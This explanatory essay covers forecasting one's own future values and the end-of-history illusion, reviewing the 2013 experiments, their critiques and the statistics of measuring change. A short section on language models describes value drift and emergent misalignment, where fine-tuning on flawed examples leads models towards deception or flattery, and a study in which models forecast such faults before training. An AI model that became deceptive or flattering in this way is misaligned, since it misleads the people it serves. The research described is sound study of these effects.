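# Forecasting One's Own Future Values and the End-of-History Illusion

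## What it means to predict one's own values

Forecasting one's own future values means predicting what one will care about later. People do this implicitly all the time. Anyone who marries, has children or spends eight years training for a profession relies on a guess that they will still want roughly what they want now.

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68 how much they had changed in the past ten years, how much they would change in the next ten, or both. Young, middle-aged and older people alike believed that they had changed a lot and would change fairly little from then on. Yet a forty-year-old who thinks the last decade changed them a lot has, on the face of it, a good reason to expect some change in the next one. The researchers called this pattern the end-of-history illusion, in which people acknowledge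 that they have changed in the past but predict less change in themselves than will occur. Later researchers dispute how much of the pattern is an error, and much of the dispute is about what counts as a value and what counts as a change.

### Values, preferences and traits

A value is a lasting view of what matters that guides many choices. In the most influential account, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives (*A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, 2023). Honesty, for example, applies to work, school, sport, politics and friendship. An attitude, by contrast, is about something in particular, such as a tax or a neighbour.

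Most of the content is in the clause about importance. Few people reject security or kindness outright, but they differ in which values they will give up for the sake of other values. Schwartz's example is going to church, which may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, but mean giving up some pleasure, independence and excitement. Two people can hold all of these values and still spend Sunday morning differently because they rank them differently. Schwartz adds that values involve feelings, so people who prize independence get upset when someone threatens it.

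A preference is a liking for one particular thing, such as a band, a dish or a kind of holiday. It can change while a person's values stay the same. Someone who switches from heavy metal to free jazz may value excitement as much as ever.

A personality trait is a habitual pattern of behaviour. Psychologists usually measure five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. A person's traits can conflict with their values, which are what they think is worth pursuing. For example, a chronically untidy man may care a great deal about order and be ashamed of his messy desk.

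Careless questions blur these distinctions and can make an accurate forecast look wrong. Schwartz gives the example of a well-known set of four questions that sorts people into "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, and "post-materialists", who put self-expression and quality of life first. When researchers replaced the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs wording produced more of them when unemployment was high, and the prices wording produced more when inflation was high. A researcher who asked the same people such questions ten years apart could easily mistake a change in the economy for a change in their values.

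### Schwartz's ten values

Schwartz's list avoids topics of the day. He derives its ten basic values from three requirements of human life: meeting bodily needs, coordinating with other people, and ensuring that groups survive. Quoidbach and colleagues and several later teams used these values in their experiments.

| Value | What the person seeks | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently, creating, exploring | Openness to change |
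| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success through competence that others recognise | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society | Conservation |
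| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Understanding and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz concedes that nobody can settle definitively whether his list of ten values is complete, but he reports one decent test. Researchers in 18 countries added items that they thought the list had left out. The added items fell under the existing ten values and did not form an eleventh.

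The ten values form a circle. Neighbours on it, such as power and achievement, rest on similar motives and are easy to pursue together. Values on opposite sides conflict. For example, time spent pursuing personal success can't be spent helping people in need. A prediction about one value should therefore constrain predictions about its opposite. Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020) point out in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* that when researchers have followed people over time, opposed values have tended to move in opposite directions.

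People do not seem to forecast that way, at least when they are young. Foad and colleagues asked 124 British undergraduates to rate how important various values were to them in the past, are now and will be in the future. Half the students rated both self-enhancement values, such as wealth and influence, and self-transcendence values, such as equality and helpfulness. On average, they expected both to keep growing in importance. That combination would be unusual, but the study did not follow up with the students, so it cannot show that they were wrong.

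### How much, in which direction, into what

People can answer three different questions when they forecast their own values, and being good at answering one does not guarantee being good at answering the others.

Researchers can simply ask people how much they will change, a question people can answer without any idea of what the change will be. In one of their follow-up studies, Quoidbach and colleagues asked 1,163 adults only how much they would "change as a person" over the next ten years. Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, asked students in Britain and Macau a similar question about values, answered on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). The same students also rated each of ten values twice, once for today and once for ten years ago or ten years ahead, on a scale from −1 (opposed to one's values) to 7 (of supreme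 importance). Rating each value twice takes more work but gives researchers far more information.

Predicting direction means predicting whether a given value will rise or fall in importance. General knowledge helps, since values shift with age in fairly predictable ways, as Setionago (2026) reports in *How your personal values change as you age*. Older people tend to give more weight to security and tradition and less to novelty. A twenty-five-year-old might reasonably guess that their own values will change in the same way.

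Young people may be wrong to guess that they will come to share the values of today's old people. Schwartz separates several reasons why the two groups might differ. Bodies weaken with age, which makes a predictable environment more attractive, and jobs and children leave less room for risk. But people may also form their values in adolescence and keep them, in which case today's old people are cautious because they grew up in harder times. If this last explanation accounts for most of the difference, young people learn little about their own future values by looking at their grandparents.

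The hardest question is what one's whole set of priorities will be later, and decisions usually depend on the answer. Someone choosing between a secure job and one that offers more freedom needs to know whether security will outrank self-direction for them in ten years. Predicting "I will probably change a lot" doesn't help them, and "I will probably care more about security" helps only if they also know how much more.

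A person can correctly predict how much his rating of a value will change and still be wrong about the rating itself. Suppose a man rates tradition at 5 on a nine-point scale, predicts that he will rate it at 7 in ten years, but rates it at 3 when the time comes. He correctly predicted a two-point change, but his rating moved in the opposite direction, so his prediction of the rating was off by four points.

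### Predicted, actual and recalled change

Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, define exactly the quantities that researchers compare. The definitions require four ratings from each person. On the first occasion, the person gives a current rating and predicts their rating on the second. On the second occasion, they give a new current rating and try to recall their original one.

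- Predicted change is the prediction minus the first rating.
- Actual change is the second rating minus the first rating.
- Recalled change is the second rating minus the recollection of the first.

Suppose Anna, at thirty, rates tradition at 4 and predicts that she will rate it at 5 when she is forty. At forty she rates it at 7 and recalls having rated it at 5 when she was thirty. Her predicted change is 1, her actual change is 3, and her recalled change is 2.

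Measuring actual change over a decade takes a decade, so it is easier to compare predicted change with recalled change. But a gap between the two does not, on its own, show which is mistaken. Anna predicted a change of 1 and recalls a change of 2, which suggests that she underestimated how much she would change, and in her case that is correct. But suppose that at forty she had rated tradition at 5 and misremembered her earlier rating as 3. Predicted change would still be 1 and recalled change still 2, even though her forecast would have been exactly right and only her memory wrong.

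Each kind of change can also be measured as directional change, which keeps the sign, or absolute change, which keeps only the size. If one person's score for security goes from 5 to 8 and another's goes from 8 to 5, the average directional change is 0, because +3 and −3 cancel, while the average absolute change is 3. Someone who saw only the directional average could wrongly conclude that neither person had changed.

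In one study, Molouki and colleagues had 155 college students rate themselves on five personality traits, on a scale from 0 to 100, and then again a year later. About half the students had lower ratings overall the second time, by an average of 12.25 points, and the other half had higher ratings, by an average of 13.07 points. The net change across the whole group was about a third of a point. The students' value ratings also showed large individual changes that averaged out to nearly zero.

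Changes in opposite directions can cancel out over time as well as between people. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, combined eight long-running surveys covering 166,971 people. Average satisfaction with leisure falls from youth to midlife, then rises until retirement. Its net change between the ages of 15 and 90 is only about 0.11 standard deviations, but the yearly changes add up to 1.66 if their signs are ignored. Even that total misses some change, because it is calculated from the average at each age, so people who move in opposite directions at the same age have already cancelled out.

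One reason not to always use absolute change is that it discards the direction of change, which is what many people most want to know. Quoidbach and colleagues scored value change as an absolute difference, so, as Foad and colleagues note, the result does not show which way people expected their values to change.

Measurement noise also inflates absolute change. Someone whose view of security has not changed may rate it 6 one year and 7 the next. Absolute change counts this as a full point, whereas such errors tend to cancel out in a directional average. Molouki and colleagues found non-trivial noise when they gave a separate group their two personality questionnaires twice within two weeks. The two sets of answers correlated at about 0.80 for the shorter questionnaire and 0.92 for the longer one, though few personalities change much in that time. Predictions probably contain less of this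 noise because people make them in the same sitting as their current ratings. Actual absolute change can therefore exceed predicted absolute change even among people who know themselves very well.

Researchers must also choose between raw and relative scores. If a woman rates all ten values one point higher at forty than she did at thirty, her raw scores show an absolute change of 1 on every value. If a researcher first subtracts her average rating at each age, as Schwartz generally recommends, the change is 0, because her priorities are in the same order and the same distance apart. The relative score fits Schwartz's definition better, but it misses the change in someone who has really come to care more about everything.

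### Language models

Researchers can put the same questions to a language model, a program that learns to predict text from a very large amount of writing. Post-training is all the training after that stage, including the training that makes the model an assistant. It typically begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on example requests with good answers. Next comes preference optimisation, in which they use pairs of answers, one marked as better, to adjust the model towards the better kind. In the broad sense, fine-tuning is any further training of a finished model on chosen examples or rewards. It changes the model's behaviour, and the model ordinarily has no influence over the decision to do it.

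Such a change is value drift, a change in an agent's values over time that the agent did not choose, whether or not it notices. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured it by asking successive saved versions of a model 550 questions on 11 contested topics. A second model classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed, and the average over a topic counted as the first model's value on that topic. When they trained a small Llama model on real chat conversations, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, coming close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of training steps. In general, supervised fine-tuning set the models' values, and preference optimisation on standard data did little to change them afterwards.

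The word "value" has a slightly different meaning here. Schwartz would call a leaning on immigration an attitude, and the method identifies positions in text, whether or not feeling lies behind them. In one respect, though, models are much easier to study than people. A developer can keep the version from before the training and question both versions on the same afternoon, so measuring actual change takes hours rather than the ten years it takes with Anna.

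Spillover, which is change in a trait that the fine-tuning did not target, makes the forecast hard. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples sometimes produces broad harmful behaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, therefore ask for predictions before training, and in one version of the task the forecaster is the model they will train. It receives a sample of the training data and a description of itself, and gives the probability that the training will make it more prone to a particular fault, such as deception or flattery. This self-forecast concerns the direction of change, but a rise counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless training data would cause in the same model.

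## The 2013 experiments

Rather than wait ten years to measure actual change, Quoidbach and colleagues checked one group's predictions against another group's memories.

### Predictors and reporters

In the three main studies, participants first described themselves as they were at the time. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of two groups. Reporters answered the same questions about themselves ten years earlier, and predictors answered them about themselves ten years later. The researchers compared predictors of each age with reporters ten years older. For example, they compared what 18-year-olds predicted for the years up to 28 with what 28-year-olds remembered of those years. There were 41 such pairs of ages, from 18 and 28 to 58 and 68.

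The experiments compared people's predictions for a decade of life with older people's memories of the same decade. Comparing each person's next decade with their last one would have been simpler but unfair. Personality changes faster in youth, so people who expect to change less from now on may well be right, as Gilbert conceded in WGBH's *You can't see it but you'll be a different person in 10 years* (2013). If thirty-year-olds predict less change for their thirties than forty-year-olds remember from theirs, then either one of the groups is mistaken or the two groups' thirties differ.

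The design can't rule out a real difference between the two decades. In 2011, forty-year-olds were remembering the years since 2001, while thirty-year-olds were predicting the years to 2021, and people may not change by the same amount in both periods. Still, it would be an odd coincidence if 28-year-olds, 48-year-olds and 68-year-olds had all just lived through an unusually turbulent ten years. Faulty memory is a much more serious worry, and the researchers put more effort into addressing it.

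### Study 1: personality

The first study had 7,519 participants with an average age of 40. They filled in the Ten Item Personality Inventory, which takes about a minute. Gosling, Rentfrow and Swann (2003) introduced it in *A very brief measure of the Big-Five personality domains* for researchers with little time. It has two pairs of adjectives for each of the five traits, such as "extraverted, enthusiastic" and "reserved, quiet" for extraversion. People rate from 1 to 7 how well each pair describes them.

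For each of the five traits, the researchers took the difference between a person's current score and their remembered or predicted one, ignoring its sign. They averaged these differences to get one measure of change per person. They then fitted a regression, an equation that estimated how strongly this measure depended on a person's decade of life and on whether they were a predictor or a reporter. The regression also tested whether the gap between predictors and reporters varied with age.

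The coefficients for this study are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. The coefficient for decade was −0.13, so older people both remembered and predicted less change. The coefficient for being a predictor was −0.14. Because the researchers coded predictors as 1 and reporters as −1, the gap between the groups is twice that, roughly 0.28 standard deviations, which is small by psychology's usual conventions. The gap did not vary detectably with age.

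In a talk that Digitalcast transcribed, Gilbert illustrated the size of the illusion by saying that 18-year-olds expected to change only as much as 50-year-olds "actually do". More precisely, they expected to change only as much as 50-year-olds remembered changing.

### Three checks on the first study

The reporters' memories may have been inaccurate and the predictions accurate. To test this, Quoidbach and colleagues measured actual change using data from Midlife in the United States (MIDUS), a survey that had assessed the personalities of 3,808 adults in 1995–1996 and again in 2004–2006.

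MIDUS used a different questionnaire with a different scale, so the researchers could not compare points with points. They used the intraclass correlation, a number that shows how closely two sets of scores for the same people agree. As Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) explain in *Intraclass correlation*, it is a ratio:

intraclass correlation = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + unwanted variance)

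If everyone gets the same score both times, there is no unwanted variance and the ratio is 1. The ratio falls as people's scores change more. The consistency version of the statistic ignores any shift that is the same for everybody, while the absolute-agreement version counts it as disagreement. Suppose three people score 2, 4 and 6 on extraversion and ten years later score 3, 5 and 7. The consistency version is still 1, because their order and spacing are the same, but the absolute-agreement version is about 0.89. Quoidbach and colleagues used absolute agreement, which is sensible because people who have all become more extraverted have changed.

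| Scores compared | People | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| First and second MIDUS measurements | American panel | 0.52 |
| Current and remembered personality | Reporters in study 1 | 0.51 |
| Current and predicted personality | Predictors in study 1 | 0.65 |

Higher figures mean less change. Remembered change was therefore almost as large as the change MIDUS had measured, while predicted change was clearly smaller. The researchers concluded that the gap between remembered and predicted change came at least partly from errors of prediction.

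This is the paper's best evidence that the predictions were wrong, but it is weaker than it looks. In *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, a critique published by the British Psychological Society, Jarrett (2013) objected that the two surveys used completely different measures of personality. The statistic also depends on how much people differ to begin with, so the same amount of change gives a higher figure in a more varied sample. The age difference between the samples, however, supports the researchers' conclusion. The MIDUS panel was about seven years older on average, and older people change less, so a panel as young as the French one would probably have shown even more actual change.

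Measurement noise is a bigger problem, since it probably inflates the change measured in MIDUS more than the change that predictors and reporters described in one sitting. When Gosling and colleagues gave 180 students the ten-item inventory twice, six weeks apart, the scores correlated at only 0.72 on average. The average for a longer, 44-item questionnaire was 0.80 over two weeks.

A rough correction is to divide the observed figure by the one the questionnaire would give if nobody had changed. If the MIDUS questionnaire would have given 0.80, the corrected figure is 0.52 ÷ 0.80 = 0.65, exactly what the predictors predicted. If it would have given 0.90, the corrected figure is 0.58, and the predictors did underestimate change. This correction favors the predictors, because their own 0.65 must contain some noise too. The conclusion depends on how repeatable the MIDUS questionnaire is, and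 the paper cites evidence only that the questionnaire agrees with similar scales.

The second check tested whether reporters and predictors understood the questionnaire's words differently. "Agreeable", for example, might mean one thing to someone looking back and another to someone looking ahead. The researchers gave both tasks to a new group of 613 people, so anyone with an unusual idea of agreeableness would apply it both times. All were between 28 and 58, because the comparison needed each of them as a reporter and as a predictor. The gap remained. Its coefficient, −7.69, comes from a different kind of analysis and is not comparable with the −0.14 above. This check accounts for differences between individuals, but it would not detect a shift in meaning that affects nearly everyone when they turn from the past to the future.

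The third check addressed the possibility that people are sure they will change but don't know how. Someone who can't say whether she will become more or less extraverted may mark the same score as today, and so look as though she expects no change. So 1,163 people were asked only how much they had "changed as a person" over the last ten years, how much they would change over the next ten, or both. Predictors again gave lower answers than reporters ten years older.

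That is a good answer to the worry about confidence, at least when the question is how much one will change. Jarrett thought it did not entirely settle the matter, because the main results come from the detailed questionnaires, where a person who doesn't know the direction of a change may score best by predicting none. The single question is also weak because people have to decide for themselves what counts as changing a lot as a person, and they may use a different standard for a decade they remember in detail than for one that hasn't happened yet.

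### Study 2: values

In the study of values, 2,717 participants rated the importance of ten values from Schwartz's list. Everything else was the same as in study 1.

For values, the coefficient for being a predictor was −0.46, about three times the one for personality, which puts predictors and reporters roughly 0.9 standard deviations apart. The coefficient shrank with age but was still −0.34 among the oldest participants (predictors aged 50 and over, compared with reporters ten years older). Older people also remembered and predicted less change in their values than younger people (the coefficient for decade was −0.23).

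This result matters most for forecasting one's values, but it has the least support. All three checks were on personality. The researchers had no panel that had measured people's values twice, did not give the same people both tasks, and did not ask anyone how much their values in general would change. Jarrett made the same complaint about memory and direction, which the paper does not address for values.

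Memory may be a worse guide to past values than to past personality. People can at least recall that they used to be late for everything, but they probably never noticed how important tradition was to them on a numerical scale. If they believe that people grow wiser, or that they have, they may assume that their priorities used to be quite different. The 0.51 for remembered personality does not rule this out. The gap in values could therefore reflect a large error of prediction, a large error of memory, or a good deal of each. In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson listed the reliance on retrospective reports as a limitation of their 2013 work, and turned to a panel that measures people repeatedly.

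Guo and Spina have since run one of the missing checks by asking British students directly how much their values had changed or would change, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.10 for the past ten years and 3.83 for the next ten, so the gap does not depend on having to predict a rating for each value. But the students, who were about 22 on average, were comparing ages 12 to 22 with ages 22 to 32, so some of the difference is probably real.

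### Study 3: preferences

The third study addressed the problem of memory by asking about things people should remember more reliably than their past personality, such as who their best friend was. The 7,130 participants named their favourite type of music, holiday and food, their favourite hobby, and their best friend. Reporters said whether each answer would have been the same ten years ago, and predictors said whether it would be the same in ten years. The researchers counted the "different" answers.

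Predictors expected fewer changes than reporters ten years older remembered, with a coefficient of −0.19. The gap narrowed with age and was small (−0.08) in the oldest group. The researchers argued that faulty memory was an unlikely explanation, because people would have to keep their best friends for life and falsely remember replacing them. This argument is convincing for friends but less so for music and food, and Jarrett points out that the paper cites no data showing that people remember their old tastes accurately.

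The paper's supplement also shows that the size of this result depends on how the answers are counted and which questions are included. Quoidbach and colleagues had offered four answers, from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", and reduced them to two for clarity. With all four answers, the coefficient is −0.06, a third as large but still statistically significant. They also dropped a question about people's favourite film because more than 200 people left it blank. With that question included, the coefficient is −0.12.

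Reducing four possible answers to two can create a gap between forecasts and reports even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a woman thinks each of her five favourites has a 40 per cent chance of changing. She expects two to change, but if she has to call each one "same" or "different", she will say "same" five times and score 0. If two have changed ten years later, she will score 2 as a reporter. Her forecast and her memory are both right, yet she appears to show the illusion. This can't be shown to explain all of study 3, and the gap remained, though much smaller, on the scale that let people express doubt. Anyone who quotes the −0.19 should also mention the −0.06.

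### Study 4: paying for a concert

The researchers did not claim to know why people expect so little change, but they suspected that people like themselves as they are and find change hard to imagine. In the last study, they asked whether this expectation could cost people money. They recruited 170 adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of these, 99 named their current favourite band and the most they would pay today to see it play in ten years. The other 71 named their favourite band from ten years ago and the most they would pay to see it in the coming week.

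The first group would pay $129 on average and the second $80. The researchers concluded that people overpay by 61 per cent for a future chance to indulge a present taste. This seems striking because people normally pay less for a pleasure they have to wait for.

But the two groups were valuing different things. As Jarrett points out, people who look back at a former favourite band know what became of it. They may have hated its later albums, or seen it play so often that they don't want to go again. People who look ahead don't know what will become of their current favourite, and may reasonably hope that it will get better. Part of the $49 difference could reflect that hope, which is not an error about one's own tastes. The sums were also hypothetical.

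The study is also too small to support some of the paper's conclusions. The researchers found no sign that the gap in price varied with age. But according to the supplement, only six of the 99 people who looked ahead were 50 or older, so the study could easily have missed a fairly big difference between young and old.

### Who took part

All the participants except the 170 people in study 4 came from the website of *Leurs Secrets du Bonheur* ("Their Secrets of Happiness"), a programme on the channel France 2 that invited its viewers to take part in social science studies. They volunteered by following a link in November 2011 or January 2012. They were unpaid but were promised feedback on their wellbeing, and they filled in other questionnaires on matters such as depression, income and political orientation.

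About four in five were women. The researchers therefore analysed men and women separately, and found the gap in both. The coefficients for being a predictor were:

| Study | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | −0.14 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| Values | −0.46 | −0.39 | −0.48 |
| Preferences | −0.19 | −0.14 | −0.20 |

The shortage of men does not matter much, but the choice of programme may matter more. People who volunteer for a study of happiness, in return for a report on their wellbeing, might be more likely than others to have just been through a divorce, an illness or a change of career. They would correctly remember an eventful decade and could reasonably expect a quieter one. Random assignment to the two tasks does not rule this out, because it ensures only that predictors and reporters are equally unusual. For personality, the match between remembered change in this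 sample and measured change in MIDUS is evidence against this explanation, as far as the match can be trusted. For values, there is no such evidence.

Viewers of French television may not be representative of people in general. Guo and Spina repeated the personality and values questions with students in Britain and Macau. The British students showed the same kind of gap as the French viewers, with ratings of the ten values that differed from their present ratings by an average of 1.61 points for the past and 1.09 for the future. For the Chinese students the figures were 1.18 and 1.10, a difference that was not statistically significant. When asked directly how much their values changed, the Chinese students gave averages of 4.68 for the last decade and 4.67 for the next. Their sample was modest in size and came from one university, but they were the same age as the people in whom the 2013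 paper found the widest gap in values.

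## When predicting no change is correct

The day after *Science* published the 2013 experiments, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg objected to them in a blog post titled *Do we really underestimate how much we'll change?* In most of the experiments, people who looked ahead gave a single prediction for each question, and Quoidbach and colleagues treated the distance between that prediction and the person's current answer as the amount of change the person expected. Ellenberg pointed out that someone can be sure they will change a lot without knowing in which direction, in which case their most accurate prediction is often their current answer.

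Ellenberg called this "a somewhat subtle mistake, but a bad mistake". The magazine *The Psychologist* asked for a second opinion from the psychological statistics blogger who wrote the post *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013). The blogger found the criticism valid.

### A best guess and an expected amount

Suppose a man thinks each of his five favourites in study 3 has a 30 per cent chance of being different in ten years. He is most accurate if he answers "the same" five times, which scores 0 for predicted change. But he should expect 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 changes, and the chance that all five stay the same is only about 17 per cent. Calling one of them "different" would lower the number of answers he can expect to get right from 3.5 to 3.1. As the website Big Think put Ellenberg's argument, a person who expects to change a lot and still answers "no" to all five specific questions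 shows no bias.

Such predictions can also overstate change. If each of the man's five favourites had a 60 per cent chance of changing, he should answer "different" for all five, though only three would change on average.

Ratings work in a similar way. Suppose a woman's extraversion score will change over ten years by an amount that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A rise is as likely as a fall, and about two thirds of the possible changes are smaller than one point. Her best forecast of the change is 0. The average size of the change, ignoring its sign, is

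expected absolute change = standard deviation × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

If she marked her future score 0.8 points higher, to show that she expects to change, her forecast would be off by 1.04 points on average instead of 0.80.

A commenter on the discussion site MetaFilter made the same point about Apple shares. Someone with no reason to think the price is more likely to rise than fall may give today's price as the best estimate of the price in six months, without predicting that it will stay the same.

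The size of the average expected change can never be larger than the average size of the change. The two are equal only if the person is certain of the direction. When people have some idea of the direction, the gap between the two shrinks, as these figures for a standard deviation of 1 show:

| Average change the person expects | Change shown by the best guess | Expected absolute change |
|---|---|---|
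| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.02 |

The objection therefore matters most when people don't know which way their values will change, and hardly at all when they expect a large change in a known direction.

The best guess also depends on how one penalises errors. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* gives the example of someone who scores 50 out of 100 on extraversion and expects to move 15 points, with 35 and 65 equally likely. The average of the two is 50, so the person seems to predict no change. That forecast minimises the squared error, but it is certain to be wrong. A forecast of 65 would be exactly right half the time and would miss by the same 15 points on average. This problem does not arise with a bell curve, because the middle value minimises both the squared error and the average miss, and is also the most likely to be right.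 Personality change is probably closer to a bell curve, since small changes are usually more common than large ones.

A forty-year-old who remembers becoming more outgoing over the past decade reports that one change, and its full size counts. A thirty-year-old predicting the next decade has to give one estimate for many possible futures, so possible increases and decreases cancel out before she answers. The 2013 analysis therefore compared the absolute value of an average, for predictions, with an average of absolute values, for memories.

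Some evidence suggests that people give sensible best guesses. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* includes a study in which adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but expected no change in either trait over the next ten. That matches meta-analyses, which find that openness rises until adolescence and then stays level until old age, and that one part of extraversion follows a similar course. The participants were right about the average person, though many of them will presumably change in one direction or the other.

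### Random error in measurement

Errors in the questionnaires can also widen the gap between predicted and measured change, by making people seem to change more than they did. Suppose a man is exactly as extraverted at forty as he was at thirty, but each of his scores includes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, perhaps because of his mood or how he reads a word that day. The difference between his two scores then has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71, so on average he appears to have changed by 0.71 × 0.80 ≈ 0.56 points.

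An error of this size is common. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 1, it corresponds to a reliability of 0.75, meaning that three quarters of the variance in scores reflects real differences between people. The ten-item questionnaire used in study 1 was slightly less reliable than that when Gosling and colleagues gave it to the same students twice.

Error adds less to measured change when the true level has also changed. If the man's true level had changed by an amount with a standard deviation of 1, his measured change would average 0.98 instead of 0.80. The error would add only 0.18, compared with 0.56 when he stayed the same. Error therefore exaggerates change most in stable people, particularly older ones. A researcher who ignored it could conclude that older people badly underestimate how much they will change, when most of the measured change is noise.

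Random errors cancel out when researchers average changes with their signs kept, but they still widen the spread of scores. This makes an average change look smaller in standard deviations. Wright and colleagues therefore enlarged the averages for their multi-item scales, dividing them by the square root of each scale's reliability. With a reliability of 0.64, an average change of 0.40 standard deviations becomes 0.50.

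In the 2013 paper, this kind of error matters only for the comparison with the American panel, MIDUS, because predictors and reporters each gave both sets of answers in one sitting.

### What is left of each 2013 study

Ellenberg's objection applies fully to Study 1. The check in which 613 people did both tasks doesn't answer it, because each of them still had to give a single best guess about the future.

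The comparison with MIDUS doesn't help either, although the intraclass correlation was higher for predicted change (0.65) than for measured change (0.52). People who made the best possible forecasts without knowing the direction of change would all have repeated their current scores, so the predicted correlation would have been 1. That would have been higher than the measured correlation however large the panel and however good its questionnaire. The comparison does support the accuracy of the reporters' memories, though noise in the MIDUS scores may have made the match look better than it was.

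So predictors did expect some change. They may have known about common trends, such as becoming more conscientious with age, or hoped to improve. Ellenberg's objection shows only that their answers are compatible with accurate beliefs about how much they would change.

Study 2, on values, has the largest gap, but the objection remains unanswered there because all three checks were on personality. The size of the gap doesn't answer it either. Guo and Spina's British students showed a gap of about half a point between past and future. If they had known how much they would change but not in which direction, they would have scored 0 for the future, and the gap would have been three times as large. The narrowing of the gap with age in study 2 also fits the objection, because older people change less, so cancelling rises and falls would produce a smaller gap.

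The five tastes in study 3 match the example of the five favourites almost exactly. Scoring all four possible answers helps somewhat, because it lets people express doubt. The small gap that remains under that scoring deserves some belief, unlike the rest of study 3, but four options are still a crude way to express a probability. Someone who puts the chance of change at 10 per cent and someone who puts it at 45 per cent would presumably both choose "probably the same".

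The objection does not apply to Study 4, on concert tickets, because the researchers did not take absolute differences. The study is the weakest in other respects. Someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of going off a band can offer less for the ticket, and errors in people's prices cancel out on average. If forecasts were accurate and everything else were equal, people looking ahead and people looking back should have offered about the same. But Jarrett pointed out that everything else was not equal, because people looking back knew what their old favourites had done since.

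According to *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion*, commenters on Ellenberg's blog reanalysed the raw data and found that the effect largely disappeared, though only some of the data sets allowed this reanalysis. The writer concluded that any real effect is probably much smaller and more fragile than the 2013 paper suggests. A reanalysis in blog comments is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with what happened to study 3 when people had more ways to answer.

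### The question about changing "as a person"

Quoidbach and colleagues anticipated part of the objection by asking a general question about changing "as a person". Predictors still gave lower answers than reporters, so the researchers concluded that not knowing how one will change did not cause the gap in study 1. Big Think considered the study with this question the only one that compared like with like.

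Asking people how much they will change works much better for this purpose, because someone who expects to move 15 points up or down can answer "a lot" without choosing a direction. The question also covers the whole person, which should make a high answer easier to give. Suppose five traits change independently, each following the bell curve above. The chance that all five end up within half a point of today's scores is below 1 per cent. People should therefore be almost certain that they will change noticeably in at least one respect, even if they have no idea which.

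But people may not answer that way. A woman asked how much she will change may picture the most likely version of herself in ten years and compare it with herself today. The two will look much alike, so she will answer "not much". She has measured the distance between her best guess and today, which is the quantity Ellenberg objected to. The 2013 data can't show how many people answered like this, and the same doubt applies to Guo and Spina's direct question about values. If many people do answer like this, the illusion is partly real, because they were asked for an amount of change and didn't give it. But their mistake would be in reasoning about uncertainty, and they might still give sensible odds if asked.

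Even if everyone answered with an expected amount of change, the researchers had nothing to check those answers against, because MIDUS did not measure how much people had "changed as a person". The gap could therefore come from people exaggerating how much they have changed. Neither of the researchers' two main defences deals fully with both faulty memory and Ellenberg's objection. The comparison with MIDUS deals with faulty memory but is open to Ellenberg's objection. The general question answers that objection at least in part, but it still relies on people's memories.

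Wright and colleagues avoided some of these problems by asking 887 Americans how much each of 25 characteristics changes on average between the ages of 15 and 90, on a scale from "not at all" to "a lot". Nobody had to guess a future score, and because the researchers compared characteristics with one another, it matters less what each person means by "a lot". People rated the five personality traits as changing less than nearly all the other characteristics, whereas in the long-running surveys the traits changed about as much as the others and often more. So people seem to think personality is more fixed than it is. But the questions were about average change in the population, and people may well judge themselves differently.

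### What a fair test needs

A fair test has to ask people for an amount of change or, better, for the probability of each possible outcome. Suppose a man rates tradition at 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Asked about his rating in ten years, he gives a 40 per cent chance to 5, 20 per cent each to 4 and 6, and 10 per cent each to 3 and 7. His best guess is still 5, but his expected absolute change is 0.8 points, which a researcher can calculate without relying on his idea of what "a lot" means. Tastes are even simpler to test, because people can give the chance that each favourite will change, and the researcher can compare the sum of those chances with the number that do change.

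If the illusion is real, the ranges people forecast for their future values will be too narrow, and changes they gave a 10 per cent chance will happen more than 10 per cent of the time. To find out what the 2013 question measures, researchers could also ask the same people how much they will "change as a person" and check whether those who forecast wider ranges say they will change more.

The other half of the test is to measure the same people again, with a questionnaire of known reliability. Giving it twice within a couple of weeks, when hardly anyone has really changed, shows how large the random error is. The researcher can then remove the error from the change over ten years:

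variance of real change = variance of measured change − 2 × variance of the error

If measured change has a variance of 1.5 and each of the two measurements has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the errors add 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 to the variance. The variance of real change is therefore 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which corrects the average absolute change from 0.98 to 0.80. This correction works for a group, but it can't show which individuals really changed and which were merely in a different mood.

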